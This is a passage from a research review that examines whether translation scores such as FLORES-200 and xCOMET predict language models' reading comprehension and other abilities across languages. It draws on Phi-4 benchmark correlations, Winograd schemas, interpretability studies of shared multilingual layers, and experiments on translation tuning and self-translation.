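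The amount of text still differs within a tier. There is probably far more Albanian than Shan on the web, so the high correlation in the low tier could partly reflect those differences. Tiers also include different language families and scripts, which could affect both scores.

The other benchmarks have too few languages for such a division. The figures fit tiers that combine classes 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. If so, the 0.98 for Global MMLU comes from only four languages (Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba), and the −0.30 for MGSM comes from Bengali, Swahili and Thai, in which Phi-4 solved 2%, 0% and 0% of the problems. Issaka and colleagues warn that the small groups are not definitive evidence about resources.

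### Small samples and failed tests

The correlations between WMT24++ and the African benchmarks mean little because they are based on only three languages. If two sets of three scores are unrelated and normally distributed, r will be above 0.95 or below −0.95 about one time in five.

AfriMMLU's high correlation depends on French and Swahili. Without those two languages, r with xCOMET drops from about 0.94 to −0.07, an even larger drop than with BLEU. The medium tier's correlation of 0.815 depends on Swahili too. If that tier consists of Swahili and six other class 2 languages, r with xCOMET is 0.79, and it drops to −0.11 without Swahili.

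Phi-4's scores on MLQA are all close to zero, so even rounding affects the correlation. The reported correlation with MetricX is 0.95, but it is 0.88 when calculated from the printed scores, which are rounded to two decimals.

Faulty benchmark scores can also hide a real correlation. Phi-4 scores very low on MGSM in Russian and Chinese, probably because of the scoring software rather than its mathematical ability. The correlation between its MGSM scores and its FLORES-200 translation quality, as measured by xCOMET, is 0.71 when calculated from the published scores for all ten languages, and 0.93 when Russian and Chinese are excluded.

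The result for the eight remaining languages does not prove that translation predicts mathematical ability. Leaving out inconvenient results after seeing them is a poor way to test a claim, and the eight languages form two clusters, four scoring about 30% to 40% and four scoring 0% to 2%. But Phi-4's correlation on MGSM should not count against the proxy until someone has checked the answers by hand. Other models, such as the 27 in the PluraMath study, provide stronger evidence that the link with mathematics is weak.

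### Shared passages and machine-translated questions

Belebele and FLORES-200 share passages, which could also raise the correlation. A model that has memorised these passages, such as the BLOOMZ model Tan and colleagues studied, may do better on both tests.

Belebele scores correlate with xCOMET translation scores at 0.93 on FLORES-200 and 0.83 on WMT24++. The overlap between Belebele and FLORES-200 may explain part of this gap. But WMT24++ covers only 51 of the 115 languages and leaves out most of those where Phi-4 has low Belebele scores, so the narrower range of scores should lower the correlation even if the overlap has no effect.

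The FLORES-200 scores for the same 51 languages give a correlation of about 0.88, so roughly half of the drop comes from the choice of languages. The rest could come from the shared passages, the different kinds of text in WMT24++, or chance. The shared passages may therefore raise the correlation a little, but they are not the main reason it is high.

For HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, machine translation of the questions could be a larger problem. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that errors in translated questions are associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for faults in the English originals and whether models answer the English version correctly. If translation software makes more errors in low-resource languages, the questions will be worst in the languages that Phi-4 translates badly. Its translation and benchmark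 scores would then correlate to some extent even if it understood all the languages equally well.

This may partly explain why HellaSwag correlates so highly with xCOMET (0.97). Researchers could test this by having speakers of a few low-resource languages correct the questions in those languages, then measuring how much the correlation falls.

### Whether this matters for screening

Supporters of translation-first screening can reply that it only has to detect the gap between languages that a model supports and those it does not, and that it does not need to rank German against Chinese.

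Phi-4's scores partly support this reply. The table groups the 115 languages by their xCOMET scores on FLORES-200.

| xCOMET | Number of languages | Range of Belebele scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or higher | About 50 | 56% to 90% |
| 0.30 to 0.49 | About 20 | 29% to 74% |
| Below 0.30 | About 45 | 25% to 57% |

With a pass mark of 0.50, the lowest reading score among the languages that pass is 56%, for Nepali. That is well above guessing, but Phi-4 still gets more than four out of ten questions wrong, so a pass does not guarantee good comprehension.

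The screen more often makes the opposite mistake, failing languages that the model understands. Latvian and Icelandic fail, although Phi-4 answers more than 70% of the questions correctly in both. In the lowest group, nearly 40 languages have xCOMET scores between 0.20 and 0.24, but their reading scores range from 25% in Shan to 57% in Cebuano. xCOMET's poor coverage of some languages probably explains part of this. Evaluators who stop testing a language once it fails the screen would miss some that the model understands fairly well.

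For Phi-4, a table of resource classes would be a worse proxy for understanding than translating thousands of sentences. Georgian is in a higher-resource class than Albanian (3 versus 1), but its reading score is 48% and Albanian's is 73%. A better count of the text available in each language might work as well as translation, so a fair test would compare translation with the best such count and not just with the classes.

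These results come from a single model, and the pass mark of 0.50 was set and tested on the same scores. The pass mark would have to work for other models before anyone could rely on it. It might also work less well in languages without a reading test, which are the ones that need a screen, because the relation between translation and reading could be different there. Rajaee and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, conclude that the languages in current datasets tend to make models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

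### Analyses that would settle the question

The most direct approach is to control for the amount of training text in each language, which requires models whose developers have published those amounts. A regression could then test whether translation scores still predict reading scores among languages with the same amount of text.

*English is Not All You Need* (2026) did something similar for the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Its regression accounted for each model's size and family, the task, and whether the training data included the language being tested. Training on a wider range of languages was still associated with better results, so direct exposure to the tested language was not the only factor. The same method would work with translation scores added to the regression.

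An experiment would give stronger evidence than a regression. Researchers could train copies of one model with different amounts of text in a few languages and see whether translation and reading comprehension improve together. They could also add translation examples to the training data for some languages but not others. If translation improved in those languages and reading comprehension stayed the same, a high translation score would not be a reliable sign of comprehension.

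Comparisons within resource tiers would be more useful if researchers reported how many languages each tier contains, how much the scores vary and how uncertain each correlation is. They could also replace the tiers with a continuous measure of how much text is available in each language, since a tier can contain languages as different as Albanian and Shan.

Ranking several models within one language removes the effect of differences between languages. But a stronger model is likely to translate and read better in every language, so a high correlation might show only that some models are better overall.

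Subtracting both kinds of average would deal with this. For each score, researchers would take away the model's average across languages and the language's average across models, then add back the overall average:

adjusted score = score − model average − language average + overall average

The remaining variation shows whether a model does better or worse in a language than its general strength and the language's general difficulty would predict. If models that translate into Hausa unexpectedly well also read it unexpectedly well, neither the amount of Hausa on the web nor the models' overall strength can explain the link. One model might still have learned from more Hausa text than another, so this analysis would not replace the training experiment.

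The differences left to explain would be small. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute 7% to 9% of the variation in scores to particular combinations of model and language, which amounts to a typical deviation of about five percentage points. Detecting a pattern in differences this small takes many scores, but the study by Issaka and colleagues, which covers 14 models and 115 languages, would provide 1,610 pairs of translation and reading scores.

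## Why the same abilities may serve translation and understanding

If translation and reading scores still correlate after researchers account for training text, both tasks probably depend on some of the same abilities. One argument for this, made in 1960, is that nobody can reliably translate certain sentences without understanding them. Newer evidence is that text in different languages seems to pass through a shared stage of processing inside language models.

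### Sentences that require knowledge of the world

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. In English, "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, while French has a different word for each. A human translator picks the enclosure at once, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.

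The surrounding text does not give those sizes. Looking at which words occur together does not help either, because "the pen was in the inkstand" and "the inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means a writing tool only in the first.

Bar-Hillel concluded that a translation machine would need a "universal encyclopedia". He thought this hopeless, since people can infer endless facts they never stored. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five. Translation still requires such knowledge, but language models have since learned a great deal of it from text, so the obstacle looks much smaller than it did in 1960. Bar-Hillel also noted that the hard part is working out what a word means, which comes before translation proper. Answering a question about where the boy found his toys requires the same step.

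Pronouns can cause the same difficulty. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" into French, a translator has to work out what "it" refers to, because the pronoun is *il* for *trophée* (masculine) and *elle* for *valise* (feminine). Here "it" is the trophy, so the translation is *il est trop grand*. If "large" changes to "small", "it" is the suitcase, and the translation becomes *elle est trop petite*. Choosing the right pronoun requires knowing that an object won't fit if it is too large or its container is too small.

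Researchers call such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Davis (2016) recounts in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* that Winograd justified the original example in 1970 by its importance for translation into French. Davis adds that whenever a target language requires a distinction that the source language leaves open, someone can write a sentence whose translation depends on background knowledge. A translator may not need that knowledge if the target language leaves the distinction open too. Turkish, for example, has a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so a translator into Turkish can leave open what is too large.

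### How translation systems handled these sentences

In 2016, translation systems were far from passing such tests. Davis found that Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "they" in "The girls sang a song and they danced" into French as the masculine *ils*, although "they" can only mean the girls.

Five years later, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) built a larger test, *Wino-X*, from English sentences like the one about the trophy. Each sentence came with two translations into German, French or Russian that differed in the gender of the pronoun. They checked which translation a system considered more probable. Nine systems, three for each language, chose correctly between 49.6% and 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Bilingual people who judged 100 examples per language got 84% to 88% right.

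The systems tended to choose pronouns common in their training text, and the word that determines the meaning, such as "large", had little effect on their choice. Further training on similar sentences greatly reduced the bias in German and Russian but raised accuracy by no more than 3.2%. In *The Box is in the Pen*, a related test named after Bar-Hillel's example, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that translation systems were at most 60.1% accurate.

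These results weaken the case for using ordinary translation scores as a proxy. The best English–French system in the Wino-X study had a BLEU score of 41.1 on a standard test, yet it chose the right pronoun only 51% of the time. Sentences that depend on knowledge of the world are too rare to affect an average score much, and Bar-Hillel conceded that a whole article might not contain one. A good score on FLORES-200 is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle such sentences.

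Large language models do better on pronouns, though the evidence comes from an easier test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 models on pairs of English sentences in which, for example, a speaker mentions a river and then says how good it is to see "it" again. The models also received a French translation of the first sentence, which called the river either *rivière* (feminine) or *fleuve* (masculine), and had to choose the matching pronoun. GPT-4o, when told to reason step by step, was right 97% of the time, while a small version of the translation model NLLB scored 64%. The example requires linking a pronoun to a noun in another sentence, but not knowing which object fits inside another.

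*Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 translated ambiguous words better than GPT-4o, but that non-reasoning models did better on sentences with ambiguous grammar.

Some evidence suggests that FLORES-200 scores reflect a model's ability to resolve ambiguity. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) tested translation of ambiguous words from English into five widely spoken languages and found that gains in accuracy on these words came with better overall translation on FLORES-200. However, better general language skills could explain both improvements, and the study did not include low-resource languages.

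Even a perfect score on Winograd schemas would not prove that a model understands. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) notes that researchers solved the original set by training models on related data, without any particular progress in commonsense reasoning.

### Three stages inside a language model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each updating a list of numbers for every token. According to the three-stage account, the early layers turn text in any language into a shared representation of its meaning, the middle layers work on that representation, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. If so, translating a Swahili sentence and answering a question about it would begin with the same step. The account would also explain why the similarity between a model's representations of a language and of English predicts both reading and translation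 scores.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for these stages in Llama-2, a Meta model whose training text was about 90% English. They used a method called the logit lens. After its last layer, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

probabilities = softmax(U × h)

Here h is the list of numbers for the current position, U is a matrix that converts it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same formula to h from earlier layers to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

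In one prompt, the model had to give the Chinese word for French *fleur* after four worked examples. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English word "flower" had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and in the last few layers the Chinese word overtook it. The same happened in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence instead of translating.

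Wendler and colleagues think the model's middle layers represent concepts in a way that is closer to English than to other languages, because English dominates the training text. This would not require the model to translate everything into English.

A comparison of models with different training text supports this. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found that when Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, processed English text, the representations in its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, they were not clearly closer to any one language. Yet BLOOM, too, represented an English sentence and its Chinese translation more similarly than two unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This test used 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs.

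Wu and colleagues tested whether similar representations across languages affect what a model writes. They took the difference between Llama-3's internal representations of "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's calculations while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, or more negative when the researchers reversed the sign. Computing the difference from English words worked about as well as computing it from Spanish or Chinese ones, with little loss of fluency. Later layers therefore use the shared representation, at least for a quality as simple as sentiment.

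The logit lens shows only what is close to a word in the vocabulary. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used a more detailed method. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then trained a second network to break each model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept or kind of word. For each feature, they measured how evenly it was active across the five languages:

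H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the languages, and p is each language's share of the texts in which the feature is active. H is scaled from 0 to 1, so it is 0 for a feature active in only one language, 0.43 for one equally active in two, and 1 for one equally active in all five. In 12-layer models, average H was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This pattern held whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training text.

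The researchers also found a small set of features in the last layers that control the output language. They could suppress one language and make the model continue in another by changing these features.

They conclude that the shared stage is a property of the architecture, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats this. The claim is too strong, because their models with only four layers did not show the pattern. All five languages in the study have plenty of text, so it does not show that a model brings Wolof or Shan into the shared space as well as it does these five.

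Larger models may share more processing between languages. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The amount of shared processing increased with model size.

### Failures in the last stage

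Bafna and colleagues found failures of expression that they call the translation barrier, and the three-stage account would place these failures in the late layers. Their test used 400 English words, 100 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They used Google Translate to get equivalents, including synonyms, in 36 languages. Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into all 36, for 108 language pairs.

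The researchers applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. They counted a concept as found if any layer before the final one produced a correct word for it in any language other than the source. The share of failures due to the last stage is then:

share = (concept found, but final word wrong) / (all wrong final words)

Suppose a model finds the concept for 80 of 100 words but writes only 40 of them correctly in the target language. Of its 60 failures, 40 come from the last stage, a share of 67%. The actual averages over all target languages were:

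| Source language | Aya: concept found | Aya: failures in last stage | Llama: final word right | Llama: failures in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 85% | 72% | 40% | 68% |
| Hindi | 76% | 60% | 34% | 58% |
| Telugu | 25% | 18% | 32% | 52% |

The last stage was the main problem, especially for languages with fewer resources. It accounted for 91% of Llama's failures from Spanish into Marathi. Its share of Aya's failures for Telugu is low only because Aya seldom understood the words.

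More than 90% of the words that the models got right had already appeared correctly in another language in an earlier layer. That language was often not English, which made up 49% of the correct intermediate words in Llama and 31% in Aya. In a check of four language pairs, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama found the concept about as often as the smaller version but wrote the right word more often, which suggests that size mainly helps the last stage.

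The method probably exaggerates the barrier. A concept counts as found if it appears once, in any of several layers and any of dozens of languages, but the final word must match a listed equivalent in one particular language. If Google Translate's list for Marathi lacks a valid synonym, a correct answer that uses it counts as a failure of the last stage.

The stages are also less separate than the account suggests, because the target language affects more than the final wording. Given the same Spanish input, Aya found the concept 33 percentage points more often when translating into English than when translating into Amharic.

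The task was itself single-word translation. Bafna and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for summaries or open-ended answers, where it is harder to define a correct intermediate answer.

### Evidence from training

If the middle layers are shared, teaching a model something in English should improve it in other languages. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, trained some copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on mathematics problems in English. They trained other copies on general tasks in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no mathematics. Finally, they took a mathematics copy and replaced some of its first layers, and in some versions its last ones, with those of a language copy. The average percentages of MGSM problems solved were:

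| Test language | Original model | General training in the language | English mathematics | Swapped layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 40.1 |

Training in English mathematics raised scores in all four languages by about 5 to 9 points. The gains remained when the researchers reset the first five and last two layers of the models trained on mathematics to their original values. So most of what the models had learned about mathematics was in the layers between, as the three-stage account predicts.

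The benefit of swapping is less certain. It added about three points in Swahili and Telugu, or seven or eight more correct answers on a test of 250 problems. It added almost nothing in Bengali, and in Japanese the combined models did worse than the mathematics copies. These figures are also for the best of several ways to swap the layers.

One successful version took no final layers directly from the language copy. That makes sense if late layers mainly produce text, since an MGSM answer is only a number. Solving math problems in Swahili would then depend on translation ability mostly for reading the problem.

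Researchers can test more directly whether translation and understanding share abilities by training a model to translate parallel text and checking whether it improves at other tasks. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhu and others, who trained Llama-2 on translations and English-only instructions. The model became better at reasoning in other languages, despite receiving no instructions in them. English training alone can also have this effect, as the mathematics copies show, so only the gain beyond that from English instructions can be attributed to parallel text.

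The general training in the layer-swapping study gives a rough idea of how large such effects can be. It included translation, question answering and other tasks. Math scores rose by 8 points in Telugu, 4 in Bengali and 2 in Japanese, and did not change in Swahili. Translation may have contributed only part of these gains. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose which copies to keep mainly by their FLORES and Belebele scores, with MGSM as a further check.

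A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same Swahili sentences and their translations. One copy would see each sentence next to its translation, and the other would see all the sentences shuffled. If only the first copy improved at reading Swahili, learning to translate must have helped it understand the language.

### What the account predicts

A model uses the same middle layers for every language, so differences in performance between languages should arise mostly where it turns text into the shared representation or turns the result back into words. Translation tests both steps, which would explain why translation scores are often a good guide to which languages a model handles well.

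However, two models can have very different middle layers, for example because one had more training in mathematics. Translating a sentence about a museum makes little use of that training. The account therefore gives no reason to expect the better translator to be the better model overall. This fits the weak link between translation and other tests among the 35 models compared in Japanese.

The account is testable only if its supporters specify in advance which stage a task needs. Otherwise, they could blame any mismatch between translation and another test on whichever stage was convenient. Belebele needs the early layers but hardly the late ones, so its scores should follow translation into English more closely than translation out of English. Scores for writing, such as ratings of stories in Swahili, should follow translation out of English more closely.

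Both halves of this prediction need testing, because translations into English are easier to score consistently and might correlate better with reading for that reason alone. If reading and writing scores each correlated equally well with both directions of translation, separate stages for reading and writing would add nothing to the simpler explanation that models are better at everything in languages with more text.

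Researchers could also suppress the late-layer features that a model uses to produce Marathi. The model should then stop writing Marathi but still choose the right answers about a Marathi passage. If its reading scores collapsed too, the stages would not be separate in the way proposed.

Belebele and FLORES-200 share passages, which makes another test possible. Bilingual speakers could mark which Hausa passages a model mistranslates into English, and researchers could then compare how accurately it answers questions about those passages and about the others. They would use only questions the model answers correctly in English, to exclude questions that are hard in any language. Because every passage is in Hausa, differences in training text between languages could not cause the result. If the model answered just as well about the passages it had mistranslated, its translation errors would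 be a poor sign of what it had failed to understand.

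## Where translating and understanding come apart

Translation and understanding may share abilities, but a model can have one without the other. It may read a language it cannot write, so a low score for translating into that language does not show that it fails to understand it. It may also translate well and do nothing else, translate a question correctly and still get the answer wrong, or translate a sentence about a place it knows nothing about, so a high score does not show that it can perform other tasks or knows the subject of the text.

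### Reading a language without writing it

Phi-4 translates badly into Assamese and Azerbaijani. Issaka and colleagues report BLEU scores of 4.24 and 6.88, respectively. Yet the model correctly answers 53% of the Belebele questions in Assamese and 59% in Azerbaijani, where guessing would score 25%.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

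By this formula, Phi-4 can answer 37% of the questions in Assamese, 45% in Azerbaijani and 77% in German. Its comprehension in Assamese and Azerbaijani is therefore roughly half its level in German, but its BLEU score is only a tenth of the German score in Assamese and a sixth in Azerbaijani.

BLEU probably exaggerates the contrast. It penalises Azerbaijani for its long words, and the Assamese translations have a MetricX score of 16.7 out of 25, compared with 9.5 for Azerbaijani. Either the Assamese translations are better than their BLEU scores indicate, or MetricX is unreliable for Assamese.

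Better evidence comes from Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages. One of them, OMT-NLLB, can translate from nearly all of these languages but into only about 250. Other developers' models show a similar imbalance. Human raters scored the strongest competing system for each language pair on a scale where 5 is perfect and 2.5 roughly means that the core meaning is usually preserved. Translations from lower-resource into higher-resource languages averaged 2.69, and those in the opposite direction averaged 1.61. These averages cover only 15 and 18 language pairs, and the two groups may contain different languages.

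The same team also tested many models on FLORES+ in both directions. The table shows some of the chrF++ scores for the languages with the most and the least parallel text.

| Model | Into English, most text | Into English, least text | From English, most text | From English, least text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3 billion parameters) | 63.5 | 49.3 | 57.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 64.2 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 26.4 |
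| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 64.1 | 45.7 | 56.7 | 26.3 |
| Tower+ (72 billion) | 65.0 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 22.9 |

Every model loses more points when translating from English than into it, including NLLB-200, which was trained to write these languages. Part of the loss must therefore come from the metric, the references or the difficulty of the languages. Comparing the other models with NLLB-200 removes much of that part. In the languages with the least text, Gemma 3 trails NLLB-200 by only 1.2 points when translating into English but by 6.1 when translating from English. For Llama 3, the gaps are 3.6 and 6.2, so its weakness in writing these languages is less distinct from its weakness in reading them.

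Outside FLORES+, the evaluation had to use Bible passages, which exist in 1,560 languages. When translating from English, the competing models scored about the same as random output beyond their best 300 to 400 languages. Results for translation into English are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a few names could reproduce the memorised verse. FLORES+ has a milder form of this problem, since some of its English sentences also appear in web data.

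The imbalance limits the proxy but doesn't make it useless. A model that scores low when translating from English into a language may still be able to read that language, so a screen that tests only this direction would wrongly stop further testing of languages like Assamese. Defenders of the proxy can answer that evaluators only need to run the same sentences in the other direction. They can also say that a chatbot that can't write Assamese should fail, since its users expect answers in Assamese. But an aid agency that uses a model to sort Assamese messages for English-speaking staff only needs it to read Assamese, and should go by the scores for translation into English.

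### Translating without other abilities

NLLB-200 covers about 200 languages, but its developers trained it only to translate. If a user asks in French for the capital of Mali, it can translate the question but not answer it. It still scores higher on FLORES+ than Gemma 3 and the much larger Llama 3, which can both hold a conversation. Averaged over both directions, NLLB-200 scores 48.6 chrF++, compared with 44.8 for Gemma 3 and 43.2 for Llama 3.

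A translation system can still capture some of what a sentence means. OMT-NLLB's encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Alastruey and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier to recognise toxic sentences from these numbers, using examples in only English and Spanish. Across 30 languages, the classifier averaged 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The encoder had evidently captured enough meaning for a second task, but using it for that task took extra training.

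Language models tuned for translation are a more serious problem because they look like ordinary chatbots. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) compared several with general models in *Tower+*. They scored translations from English into seven well-resourced languages with xCOMET, here on a scale of 0 to 100. They also counted how often each model followed instructions that software can check, such as a required format. For chat, they counted how often each model's answers beat those of Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) in five languages, with another language model as the judge.

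| Model | Translation | Instructions followed | Chat comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 81.93 | 67% | 13% |
| GemmaX (9 billion), translation model | 84.26 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Tower+ (9 billion) | 86.25 | 84% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 82.74 | 92% | 13% |
| Tower-v2 (70 billion), translation model | 86.40 | 51% | 4% |

GemmaX translates better than Gemma 2 into these languages but has lost nearly all ability to follow instructions. It could not translate when the prompt contained extra requests, such as a date format, so the researchers had to remove those requests.

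Tower+ shows that developers can avoid this loss. It is built on Gemma 2 and improves on it at all three tasks. Translation made up only 22% of its instruction-tuning examples, and most of the rest were mathematics, code and general questions. An earlier training stage, in which a third of the text was parallel, had raised translation scores but lowered the chat score.

Experiments on a single model show the trade-off more directly. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on a million Spanish-English sentence pairs. Its COMET score on FLORES rose from 86.0 to 87.0, while its average on eight tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills fell from 66.8 to 55.8. The tuned model also failed to follow a request for formal Spanish, using the informal words for "you" and "your". The best remedy, which penalises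 changes to the parameters that matter most for other tasks, prevented most of the loss in general skills but did not restore the formal Spanish.

Translation improved far more with a smaller Llama model and Amharic. The COMET score for translation into English rose from 45.6 to 71.5, while the average on general tests fell from 44.9 to 38.6. Those tests were in English, so it is unclear whether the model also got better at answering questions in Amharic. If it did not, this kind of tuning could make Amharic look well supported when only translation had improved.

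These results show that translation scores are not a reliable way to tell which model is better, at least when some of the candidates are translation specialists. They are weaker evidence against using the scores to rank languages, because a loss of general ability that affects every language equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

Defenders can reply that nobody would choose a chatbot from a list of translation systems, and the figures from Rei and colleagues partly support them. Across the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, the Spearman correlation between translation and chat scores works out at 0.69, or 0.92 without the three older translation specialists. But the nine remaining models range from 2 billion to more than 100 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at everything. The comparison also includes no low-resource languages. Among the 35 models that other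 researchers tested in Japanese, translation was a poor guide to most other abilities.

A few ordinary questions would be enough to identify a model like GemmaX. Tower-v2 is harder to identify because it still follows half of its instructions. Evaluators would have to add a short instruction-following test to the translation test, or ask developers how much translation data they used.

### Translating a question and still getting it wrong

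In 2023, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, tested whether models could answer a question better after translating it themselves. They compared two procedures:

- **Direct:** the model receives the question in, for example, Swahili and answers it.
- **Self-translate:** the model first translates the question into English, guided by four example translations from FLORES-200. It then receives its own translation as a new question.

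The second procedure adds no outside knowledge, so any improvement comes from abilities the model already had but failed to use. The largest LLaMA model tested, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 43.1% to 46.6% on average over five tasks. The 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM, a model trained on many languages, improved from 43.4% to 45.7%. The smallest XGLM hardly improved.

In the largest models, self-translation helped more in well-resourced languages than in low-resource ones. A model could thus have a good translation score in a language and still do much worse when asked directly in that language than when it first translated the question into English. The test may have favoured self-translation somewhat, because people had created all the datasets by translating from English, and such text is easier to translate back into English than text originally written in Swahili. For some tasks,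 Google Translate had also produced the wording of the direct prompts.

Reasoning models now do something similar without being told to. They usually write out their working in English, whatever the language of the question, and often begin by restating the question in English. Kang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between languages comes from failures at this first step. For each language, they compared four scores:

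- S₀: the model gets no help.
- S_U: a correct English translation stands at the start of its working.
- S_T: the researchers take the answer from the working instead of the final reply.
- S_UT: both changes together.

The part of the gap due to understanding is the average benefit of the translation with and without the other change:

understanding = ½ × [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

On the easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Failures to understand the question account for 58.6 points, or 87% of the gap, using the formula ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)]. Failures to write the final answer account for 2.3 points, and the researchers attribute the rest to reasoning.

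This result supports the defenders. The helpful translations came from the dataset, so they do not show that Qwen3-4B could have translated the questions itself. The same study found a high correlation between translation into English and success at mathematics, which suggests that the model could not. If so, its translation score would have correctly predicted its difficulty with Swahili.

German better illustrates how the two abilities can differ. Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% in German, and the correct translation raised this only to 89.6%. By the formula, understanding explains 1.9 of the 8.5 points by which German trails English. The remaining gap is about eight of the 125 problems, and some of it could be due to the test. The problems come from the PolyMath dataset, and Hämmerl and colleagues found translation errors in its non-English versions when they extended it to more languages.

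Hämmerl and colleagues also tried telling their 27 reasoning models to reason in English and, separately, using an NLLB model to translate the problems back into a well-resourced language. Neither method improved the results substantially. NLLB's translations of mathematics problems may contain errors that a reference translation does not, which could explain why the second result seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' findings.

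In other tests, English still has an advantage. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, models did at least as well with English instructions to reason in English as they did when both the instructions and the reasoning were in the language of the question. English helped most in low-resource languages, and the advantage was smaller for the leading commercial models than for open-weight models.

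Training explains part of the remaining gap. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to reason in French, German, Spanish, Swahili or Chinese, using about 10 billion tokens per language, and others to reason in English about the same kind of question. The average difference between reasoning in each language and reasoning in English was only 1.9% to 3.5%, mostly on complex problems. Models may therefore reason worse in Swahili largely because they were trained on so little Swahili reasoning, which a translation test does not measure.

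*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but that translating the question into English sometimes introduces errors they would probably have avoided by staying in the original language.

With a gap like this, a translation score only indicates what a model could achieve in a language if it fully used its abilities, which may be more than users get when they ask a question.

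A developer who finds a gap between a model's translation and its understanding can have the model translate every question first, which works for some tasks but not all. *No One Fits All* (2026) reports that whether this helps depends on translation quality, the language's resources and features of the model's responses. The paper also cites earlier studies in which translating first failed on questions that depend on local culture.

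### Local knowledge

A FLORES-200 sentence contains the facts a translator needs to convey. A model can translate a sentence about a Peruvian election without knowing who won it, so a high translation score is weak evidence that the model could answer a voter's question.

INCLUDE tests such knowledge with questions that people wrote for their own country or region. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 200,000 questions and answers from local exams in 44 languages, including school, professional and licensing exams. The correlation with translation is the weakest of the nine benchmarks in the study by Issaka and colleagues, with a median r of 0.62. These are some of Phi-4's scores:

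| Language | Translation (xCOMET) | Belebele | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.97 | 83% | 55% |
| Croatian | 0.80 | 81% | 75% |
| Greek | 0.69 | 83% | 42% |
| Albanian | 0.60 | 73% | 68% |

Phi-4 translates into German far better than into Albanian and has better reading comprehension in German, but it scores lower on the German exam questions than on the Albanian ones. Its reading comprehension is equally good in Greek and German, yet it scores 13 points lower on the Greek exams than on the German ones.

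These differences do not necessarily mean that Phi-4 knows more about Albania than about Germany. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) point out in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that INCLUDE asks about different subjects in different languages, for example driving licences in German and other topics in French. This helps explain why its questions are harder in some languages than in others.

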